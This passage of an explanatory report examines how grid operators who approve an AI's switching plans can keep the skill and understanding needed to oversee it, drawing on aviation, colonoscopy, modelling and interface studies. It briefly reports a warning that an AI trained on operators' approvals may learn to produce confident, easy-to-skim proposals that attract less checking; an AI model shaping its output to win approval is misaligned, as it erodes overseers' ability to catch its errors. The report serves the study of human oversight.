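A grid company could set a different default for each kind of action. A switching plan for tomorrow can wait until the operator has time. For a plan involving a line that is already overloaded, the system could alert a second operator after two minutes and let the plan expire after ten, so that nobody approves it based on old data. For a rapid voltage rise, engineers could approve the rule for connecting reactors months in advance and let the equipment apply it automatically.

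## Do operators who only approve keep the skill to take over?

If a proposal expires unanswered, or the AI fails, the operator has to find another remedy without its help. People keep that skill by using it, and an operator who only approves switching plans doesn't practise making them. Nobody seems to have measured how much skill control-room operators lose this way. The closest evidence comes from pilots and doctors who worked with automated help and then had to manage without it.

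### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

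The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. Without either aid, they went off course in only one of 48 course assignments during the arrival, though they missed assigned speeds and altitudes more often. They had much more trouble with the mental work the computer normally did. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned in training and none still practised, only one finished without a significant error. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then didn't descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing. Almost all of them still remembered how to tune the radio equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

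The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

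These pilots already had a duty much like an approver's. Standard procedures required them to check the computer's work, for example by roughly calculating where the descent should begin. If they did so, it wasn't enough to keep them good at navigating without the computer. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who actively follow the automation keep more of their skill. But a wandering mind could also have caused errors during the test, even in a skilled pilot.

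A more basic limit is that the researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown with less automation, so they could not show that the pilots who navigated badly had once done it well. The copilot in the simulator also worked for the researchers and, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the same 19 doctors before and after AI was introduced at their four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI, introduced in late 2021, marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. It was on for some days and off for others, which let the researchers limit the comparison to procedures done without it. In the three months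 before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures.

A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the doctors' skill wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not rule out other differences. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors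 whom the AI had already made worse. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate, whether or not the AI was on.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they used the AI but showed no clear benefit or harm afterwards. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

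Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 procedures over three years at one centre and found that unaided detection stayed steady. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study excluded beginners.

Responding to letters about their study, the Polish researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that there was no established solution to the loss of skill.

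Even the reassuring results may not apply to an operator who only approves. The doctors still held the instrument and searched the bowel themselves, while the AI added marks to the image. Those in Poland also still did almost half of their procedures without AI after it was introduced. A grid operator who receives a finished plan every time does far less of the work. Accountants in a 2018 study that Lenharo describes were closer to that position. When they lost a non-AI automated system they had used for more than a decade, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

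### How a better checker can leave a weaker backup

A company could prevent such losses by paying for practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why it might choose not to, even if it cares about safety. In the model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In a control room, the checker could be software that tests each switching plan and flags problems before the operator approves it.

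The model starts with how well staff can tell wrong work from sound work, which psychologists measure with an index called *d*′. At zero, the two look the same to the person judging them. The square of this index is the sum of three kinds of evidence:

*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

The 0.25 represents what people could notice without special training, *K* is the staff's skill and *C* is the information from the checker. When the checker fails, *C* drops to zero. If staff mistakenly reject 5% of sound work, their detection rate is Φ(*d*′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

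Each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before, and this creates the incentive to cut practice. For staff with a skill of 0.48 and a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), one more unit of skill raises their detection rate from about 53% to 64%. With a strong checker (*C* = 16), it raises the rate from 99.3% to 99.5%. A manager paying for the training can see that it barely improves detection on an ordinary day.

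In the model's main example, staff also lose 15% of their skill each period and gain skill from new practice and training. Practice costs money because manual work is slower. The organisation weighs that cost against the harm from missed errors when it chooses how much practice to pay for, knowing that the checker will sometimes fail. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, and a failed one has an 88% chance of still being out of action one period later.

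Gan and Gan calculated what three organisations would do if they differed only in their checkers. The table shows the results after a long time without a failure.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
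| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch.

The model makes this organisation bear the full harm from every missed error, so it isn't careless or passing the damage on to others. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% on average, against 23.0%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to keep its staff in practice. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors at the start of a failure, against 50% for one that bears all of it.

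A better average would be a good trade for many businesses, but a worse one for a power grid if errors cluster when the checker is down, for example because a storm has damaged both the communication links and the lines. The example assumes that errors are equally common at all times. A company that plans on that assumption will keep too little skill in reserve if errors cluster this way. A regulator could set a minimum, such as detecting at least half of the errors during any failure. In the example, this adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to the costs of the other two.

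Gan and Gan's figures are illustrative and do not come from any real workplace. Their argument also depends on human skill and the checker being partly interchangeable. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by giving readings that only an expert can interpret. A company with such a tool could have good reason to train its staff more. If skill fades slowly, as the Norwegian results might suggest, the reserve would shrink less.

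Other assumptions make the model too optimistic for a control room. It assumes that everyone knows at once when the checker fails, whereas FirstEnergy's operators worked for more than an hour without knowing that their alarms had failed. The model also covers only the ability to spot errors, but an operator who takes over a grid must know its current state and devise a plan too.

### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

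The organisations in the table start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and the new training takes effect in the next period. Real training usually takes longer. Gan and Gan give a simple example in which staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at 1, they fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the first training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, so the company needs about 37% more skill than the job requires on the day of the failure, unless people already in training will be ready in time.

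A failure in a control room may last only hours. Skill hardly fades in that time, so the company needs no such surplus. But there is also no time for a course, so the operators on shift must already be good enough when the failure begins. The calculation matters most for a longer failure, such as one after a cyberattack that makes a company distrust its AI for months.

Operators could also become more cautious while the checker is out. In the model, staff at the organisation with the best checker raise their detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20% of sound work rather than 5%. This helps if the work can wait, but when a line is overloaded, an operator who rejects a plan still needs another one.

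### Would hours spent approving count as practice?

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators must perform the job's functions on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours of those functions under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

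If a reactor had an AI that proposed each adjustment, shifts spent approving its proposals would probably count as performing the operator's functions. US regulations define that as holding a shift position that requires a licence and carrying out its duties. They don't set a minimum number of decisions the operator must make alone. An operator who received 200 proposals per shift, like the invented grid operator, could approve 1,000 in five shifts and satisfy the rule without choosing a single action. The annual test would better protect the skill to take over, provided the examiner turned off the AI.

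Airline pilots may not serve on an aircraft type unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the past 90 days. But landing mostly exercises hand-flying skills, which Casner and colleagues found were well preserved. A pilot could meet the requirement for years without navigating by radio beacon or working out which instrument has failed.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manually flown approach better than total flying experience did.

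Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the tool, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. A grid company could require each operator to devise a minimum number of switching plans every quarter with the AI turned off. The plans should cover different parts of the grid and different kinds of problems, since the pilots who rehearsed instrument failures were no better at handling unfamiliar ones. A simulator would make this practice safe. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

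### Asking operators what is happening

One way to find out what operators know is to pause a simulation and ask them, as Endsley and Kaber did with their students. Counting practice hours doesn't show this. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a version for working grid operators at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a simulated control room. Four utilities took part. A trainer asked at intervals during the exercises what had changed, what state the power system was in and which problems were most urgent. The trainer also asked operators to predict how an automatic protection scheme would behave later in the day, and rated the answers from 1 to 5.

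These questions cover all three parts of situation awareness, but one trainer's rating depends heavily on that trainer's judgement. A simulator records every flow and voltage, so a company could add questions with answers it can check. For an approval step, the trainer could pause the exercise just after the operator accepts a plan, hide the screens and ask:

- Which line is now closest to its limit?
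- What would happen if the neighbouring line failed?
- What output did the AI assume for the nearby power plant?
- How much further can that plant reduce its output?

An operator who can answer the first two questions but not the third understands the grid better than they understand the proposal. The last question would show whether they had noticed a reserve running down over several approvals.

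Fallon found that situation awareness alone didn't capture how the operators thought, since they also talked about operating limits, backup options and what they planned to do next. The laboratory has since designed a 12-hour course in critical thinking, with simulated exercises before, during and after the lessons. Researchers will record which displays an operator opens after an event such as a generator failure and compare the sequence with an ideal one.

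They calculate one score for which displays an operator opens and another for the order. Suppose the ideal sequence is the alarm list, the grid diagram, the voltage display and the generation display. An operator opens the grid diagram, the alarm list, the voltage display and a weather map. Three displays match, one is missing and one is extra, so the score for content is 3 out of 5, or 60%. At most two of the three matching displays are in the right order, so the score for order is 2 out of 3, or 67%. A trainer could use these scores to find gaps in an operator's routine. The scores don't measure whether the operator took in what was on the displays. Several of the engineering students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. To check understanding, researchers would have to combine the logs with questions to the operators.

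### Turning off the AI

Only a drill tests whether an operator can complete a takeover, because questions test just whether they could start one. In a drill, the trainer turns off the AI during a simulated overload, and the operator has to devise a plan, check it and carry it out. The trainer can record how long the operator takes to return the grid to a safe state and which checks they forget. A drill without warning is more realistic, because an operator who knows when the AI will fail can study the screens beforehand.

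The results mean little without a comparison. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with it turned off. They argue that some shift in skills is harmless if doctors put their attention to better use, and becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or misleading. A grid company could likewise decide which tasks its operators must still be able to do without AI, and test them on those.

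### Why rejection rates mislead

Measuring how often operators reject proposals in their normal work would be much easier, but that rate, like the approval rate for coding agents, depends on the AI as well as the operator. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong. One operator catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 1% of the sound ones. Another catches only 30% and mistakenly rejects 2.2%. Both reject about 28 proposals in 1,000, but the first lets through two errors and the second lets through 14.

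The number of rejections can also change even if the operator works exactly as before. If the AI improves and only five proposals in 1,000 are wrong, the better operator will reject about 14, half as many as before. A manager might conclude that this operator had stopped paying attention. If the manager then set a target for rejections, operators could meet it by rejecting sound proposals.

The company can measure the detection rate directly by planting proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the operator rejects. In live operation, the software would have to block a planted proposal even if the operator approved it. The company should also record the false-alarm rate.

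### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of wrong proposals. If the operator's true rate were 90%, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. The operator therefore has to catch 29 out of 29 to give the company that confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Planted errors needed if the operator misses none |
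|---|---|
| At least 90% detection | 29 |
| At least 95% detection | 59 |
| At least 99% detection | 299 |

If the operator misses one, the company needs 46 planted errors to show the same 90%. An operator who catches 95% of wrong proposals has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so failing the shorter test doesn't prove that an operator is bad at checking.

At one planted error per shift, the test takes 29 shifts, or about two months of full-time work. Planting all 29 in one afternoon would make errors far more common than in normal work, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The company could instead give ten operators three planted errors each and pool the results. This would give a reasonable picture of the whole team, but it could hide one operator who misses nearly everything. If operators warned each other about the planted errors, the result would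 be even less useful.

The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An operator who catches every plan that overloads a line might still miss a plan based on a false forecast. Measuring how well operators catch each kind of error would require a separate sample for each kind.

Tracking a gradual decline takes even more data. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 sound cases measures *d*′² with a standard error of about 0.8. In their intermediate example, *d*′² falls by about 0.37 in one period when staff stop practising. A yearly test of that size would reveal an operator who had fallen far below the standard, but could easily miss a single period's loss.

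### The long-term study that is missing

These methods exist, but nobody seems to have used them to follow control-room operators through a year or more of approving an AI's proposals. This gap is part of a wider one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI agents that help run communication networks and cloud services, with a search that extended to late August 2026. These agents are built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can use the same software tools as human staff. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a network's configuration, where an approval step would matter most. Long-term studies of the people who supervise such agents in real use appear to be missing.

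Gan and Gan outline a study that could fill the gap. An organisation would give the AI tool to its teams one at a time, in random order, and test everyone without the tool before it arrived and at intervals afterwards. Results from teams still waiting for the tool would show how much performance changed for other reasons, such as a busier season. The Polish researchers couldn't separate those effects from a loss of skill. The organisation could also assign extra practice at random to see whether it prevents a decline.

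A grid company with several control rooms could do this while it introduces a tool for switching plans. It would have to run the first test before the operators start using the tool, because it can't measure their original skill later.

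## Which ways of asking for approval preserve more understanding?

A company that introduces an AI tool also has to decide what operators must do to approve its proposals. The simplest design shows one proposal with buttons to accept or reject it. Other designs make operators think before they see the proposal, show them more of what it is based on, or ask for approval less often so that they have more time for each request. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but they mostly measured how well people decided, so their results often provide only indirect evidence of what people knew afterwards.

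### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Once people have seen an answer, they find it harder to come up with a different one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think first, which they call cognitive forcing. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

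In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they either made their own choice first and could then change it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
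| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

People caught far more of the AI's errors when they had to think first, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without any AI. The three designs that forced people to think did about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over simply waiting. Overall accuracy was the same with or without forcing, so a company that looked only at average results would see no reason to use it.

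Asking operators which design they prefer might also lead to the wrong choice. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy thinking hard.

A 30-second wait on each of 200 proposals would take 100 minutes of a 12-hour shift. Operators would have time for this when reviewing tomorrow's switching plans, but not when voltage is rising rapidly. Writing down a remedy before seeing the AI's would at least make operators look at the grid, which should help their situation awareness, though this experiment didn't measure that. Deciding first may help their mental model less, since people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments learned nothing from it.

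### Several options, or help that starts earlier

When an AI offers three plans with different trade-offs, the operator has to choose one instead of simply agreeing. GridOptions works this way, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect it to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a similar idea by giving people evidence for and against different hypotheses instead of a recommendation. Participants' decisions did not improve significantly, and they made little use of the evidence. TenneT's operators have more reason to read such evidence, because they carry out the plan and are accountable for the result. But offering alternatives doesn't help an operator who picks the top one from habit, and comparing three plans takes longer than reading one.

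Another approach is to help operators before there is anything to decide. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose another airport when their flight couldn't reach its destination. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but gave no recommendations. Pilots also used a version that did both and a version without AI.

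With the continuous hints, pilots thought more about matters the software didn't cover. When they had both the hints and the recommendations, they decided faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots who are already using the system can judge a recommendation from what they know, instead of starting with the answer and working backwards. They also found that this way of thinking could be disrupted. The study had only 32 pilots, a small number for comparing four designs.

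A grid version could mark lines near their limits and power plants with little reserve left throughout the afternoon. When a proposal arrived, the operator would already know much of what they needed to judge it. This design moves some of the work into quieter hours, so it may add little delay when time is short.

Screens can also show what the AI predicts will happen next. This makes a plan easier to check, but Dao and colleagues' results suggest it may leave people less inclined to look ahead themselves. Operators could instead predict which line will be closest to its limit at five o'clock before they see the AI's forecast, which would apply cognitive forcing to the projection. Nobody seems to have tested this with control-room operators.

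### Do displays of the AI's goals and limits help?

Designers often recommend automation transparency, which means showing operators an automated system's goals, activities and limits. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested it in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

In two of the experiments, the displays showed the activity of small pieces of automation around the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block an action under certain conditions. This transparency improved the crews' performance. In the other experiment, software carried out the steps of a procedure and showed its work on its own displays, but the benefit did not appear.

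An AI that plans a series of switching actions is more like the procedure software. The difference may arise because a display can show nearly everything about a controller that holds one temperature. With software that works through a plan, the crew also has to read about its reasons and next steps while watching the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency will help with such software.

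Other evidence is also thin. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a well-known model for displaying an AI's goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes. One study found small improvements in situation awareness, another found none, and three reported nothing about it. Designers also interpreted the model differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

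Hiding automation can be dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues point out that some engineers use "transparent" to describe a system so unobtrusive that its user doesn't notice it, rather than one whose workings are visible. Boeing chose that approach for MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see gave no benefit over a fixed display. A company may therefore do better to develop one good display than to let operators adjust how much it shows.

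### When explanations only raise acceptance

People may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without checking its content, and then accept more proposals, right or wrong. This can look like progress. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are sound, and an explanation makes an operator more willing to accept all of them. The operator may then make more correct decisions overall while also accepting more of the 10 unsound proposals.

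| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 85 |

The operator makes eight more correct decisions but lets through one more wrong proposal, and may understand the grid no better than before.

This makes some positive results hard to interpret. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people tried to avoid collisions between simulated ships with the help of an imperfect aid. Those who had learned beforehand which information the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better. They may have judged better when to trust it, or they may have benefited simply from following usually correct advice more often. Separate detection and false-alarm rates would help to distinguish these explanations.

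Explanations do reduce errors under some conditions. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A grid operator could check a plan's assumption that a plant is producing 0 megawatts if the explanation showed the live measurement beside it, but a fluent paragraph about balancing cost and security would give them little to check.

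### Advice in the controller's own style

Some air traffic researchers have tried to make advice resemble the controller's own decisions. In 2014, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst had controllers resolve traffic conflicts in a simulator and later gave them advice on disguised versions of the same situations. The advice was a replay of either the controller's own solution or a colleague's, presented as if it came from software. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

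Matching an AI's plans to an operator's style saves time and could help the operator understand the AI. Its plans would be easier to predict, so the operator might notice an unexpected action. But the experiment showed only that controllers were more willing to accept familiar advice. It did not show that they could spot bad advice. An AI that copies an operator's style may also copy their oversights. If a grid operator always forgets to check voltage, for example, the AI's plans might omit that check too. Matching may be most useful while operators are getting to know a tool, with plans in other styles added later.

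### Asking less often

Operators could spend longer on each proposal if they received fewer. In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend specifying what an AI agent may do without approval and saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The agent would need explicit verification before a consequential action, and it might offer alternatives rather than one recommendation. The paper draws on earlier research but includes no experiments, and it is about AI agents in general rather than control rooms.

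An operator who approves only consequential or unfamiliar actions becomes less familiar with ordinary ones. They may not know that the AI has been opening the same coupler six times a day, and they have less knowledge of normal proposals to compare with an odd one. The requests may also come all at once, as Waymo's backlog showed. Deciding which actions need approval is difficult too, because a familiar action can be dangerous when a crew is working in the substation.

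Approving a whole plan in advance lets the operator see how its actions fit together. In the case of the nearby plant, seeing three 30-megawatt reductions in one plan would have made the shrinking reserve obvious. But the operator is less aware of how the day is departing from the plan, and may be slow to react when it fails, as Endsley and Kaber's students were.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a variant called batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This suits software, where a person can often undo the changes. On a grid, the switches would already have moved by then, so to prevent mistakes the operator would have to review the batch before the AI carried it out. The operator could still learn what had changed from a later review.

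Operators can also approve limits instead of actions. Schneider (2026) describes software for handling major rail disruptions. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for its local decisions and adjust its settings within explicit limits. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, which should make it easier to predict. The pilot covered five scenarios in a railway simulator.

Setting limits on the AI takes little time per action and makes operators think about what could go wrong, so it could improve their understanding of the AI. But they lose knowledge of the system's current state. A water operator might know how far the AI may let a tank fall without knowing how full it is now.

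### An AI that warns when its confidence is low

If an AI could predict its own failures, operators could concentrate on those occasions. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to develop such warnings. Participants wrote programs that ran a simulated grid and raised an alarm when they might fail. A warning counted if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a failure, ideally 35 minutes before, so that an operator would have time to study the problem.

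To discourage constant alarms, the researchers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day. Once the budget was used up, a program could not raise an alarm until it recovered.

The best program kept the grid running through 16 of 24 test weeks and gave a valid warning before five of the eight failures. Before the other three, its best-timed alarm came only ten minutes ahead, too late to count. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the whole test, which is 16 for each failure it validly warned of. Many of those alarms may have marked real trouble that the program then solved, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

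Marot and colleagues also found that a more capable program can be harder to supervise. They wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for a program that took no action, but in only 10 for one that tried expert remedies. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The expert program solved the easier problems, so the failures that remained were harder to predict.

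No people took part as operators, so the competition doesn't show what operators would have understood. An operator who looks only after a warning can't notice problems that the AI doesn't recognise. They might also take silence as proof that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. Warnings are safer when they add to regular checks, and they should show both where the trouble is and what the AI is unsure about.

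### Breaks, rotation and work by hand

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the skills needed to check it. They therefore want employers to change how work is organised as well as the interface. Their proposals include enforced breaks, regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking and bar people from approving work they benefit from.

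Manual work has better evidence than most of the other proposals. In a 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks in a flight simulation. Some participants did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. Afterwards they noticed more automation failures than people who had only monitored. The experiment supports short periods of manual work within a shift but doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks.

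Rotation takes time because each newcomer has to get a feel for the process. If two grid operators swapped desks every two hours during a 12-hour shift, they would make five handovers, which would take 75 minutes in total at 15 minutes each. If they rushed a handover, they could lose track of an open problem. Rotating every few days between planning by hand and supervising the AI would require fewer handovers.

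A manager can also schedule 15 minutes every few hours for operators to review what the AI has changed, but operators will probably skip the review if new requests keep arriving. Someone else has to cover the desk during that time, or the company has to let non-urgent proposals wait.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn about training an AI on people's approvals. If tired operators accept proposals that sound confident and are easy to skim, the AI may learn to produce more of them, and operators may then check even less. The argument is plausible, but they have not shown this happening in a control room. A grid company could avoid the risk by training the AI on what happened to the grid instead of on whether operators accepted its proposals.

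### What have recent trials with operators found?

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027, has so far reported very little about operators' understanding. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research site, states that by September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. It also had methods for assessing workload and trust, and simulators ready for tests with people. The report gives no results from operators. Most entries in the project's publication list, also on CORDIS, are about algorithms. The clearest exception is Viebahn and colleagues' evaluation of GridOptions.

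*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a February presentation on the project's software, describes a tool that predicts when an AI agent will fail and an interface that shows operators risks and suggestions. The team planned to combine the parts in April at RTE, the French grid company. No results seem to have appeared yet on what operators understand when they use the combined system.

In the project's framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that an AI can support learning by explaining itself, letting operators explore a problem, requiring them to reflect or contribute, and showing them patterns in their own decisions. For example, it might show an operator that they accept almost every plan after midnight. The framework describes these functions but includes no tests of which ones work.

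*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator, built by British air traffic researchers, in which qualified controllers can watch an AI direct traffic, inspect its planned manoeuvres, take over individual aircraft and replay what happened. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* adds expert instructors, who grade the AI using assessments for trainee controllers. Both projects test the AI, but researchers could also use the simulator to test the controllers' understanding, by pausing the traffic and asking them what they know.

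People can work around an approval step. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received suggestions from an AI and had to click a button to acknowledge each one, but they often overlooked it. Many preferred the ordinary digital procedures and turned to the AI only when short of time. Some stopped using the AI altogether when the two seemed to conflict.

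### The four o'clock overload, redesigned

In the composite grid case, the AI proposed switching and a 30-megawatt reduction at a nearby plant to prevent an overload at four o'clock. The following redesign combines several of these ideas. Nobody has tested the combination, and the figures are illustrative.

At the start of the shift, the operator approves limits. If every line stays below 90% of its N-1 limit and all the usual studies have passed, the AI may carry out familiar switching without asking. It may reduce the plant's output by 20 megawatts in total before it has to ask. Throughout the day, the main screen marks lines that are approaching their limits and reserves that are running down.

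When the forecast shows the overload, the screen presents the problem without the AI's remedy. It lists the assumptions behind the forecast, with each plant's declared output beside the live measurement. If a plant has declared 0 megawatts but is producing 70, the operator can see the mismatch before any plan distracts them. The operator then notes the likely cause and a possible remedy, or marks "don't know yet".

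The AI now shows its preferred plan and two alternatives, including the more expensive one that keeps more capacity in reserve for the storm. Each plan lists every setting it would change and every check the software hasn't run. It also shows the plant's reserve shrinking from 100 megawatts at the start of the shift to 70. Before accepting a plan, the operator predicts which line will be closest to its limit at five o'clock and then sees the AI's prediction.

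The operator can accept a plan, change it, reject it or ask a colleague for help. If nobody answers by half past two, a second operator gets an alert, and the plan expires at half past three. The software repeats its checks just before switching and notifies the operator if it cancels anything.

This takes far longer than clicking "accept", so it can work only if the operator receives fewer requests. In the hypothetical shift with 200 proposals, the operator might divide the time as follows.

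| Task | Number per shift | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Actions within the limits | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary approvals | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Consequential or unfamiliar proposals | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Review all changes since the start of the shift | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Make one plan by hand | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The total is just under five hours, which leaves about seven for watching the grid, answering the telephone and dealing with surprises. The operator should understand the important decisions better, but they no longer check 180 of the 200 proposals individually.

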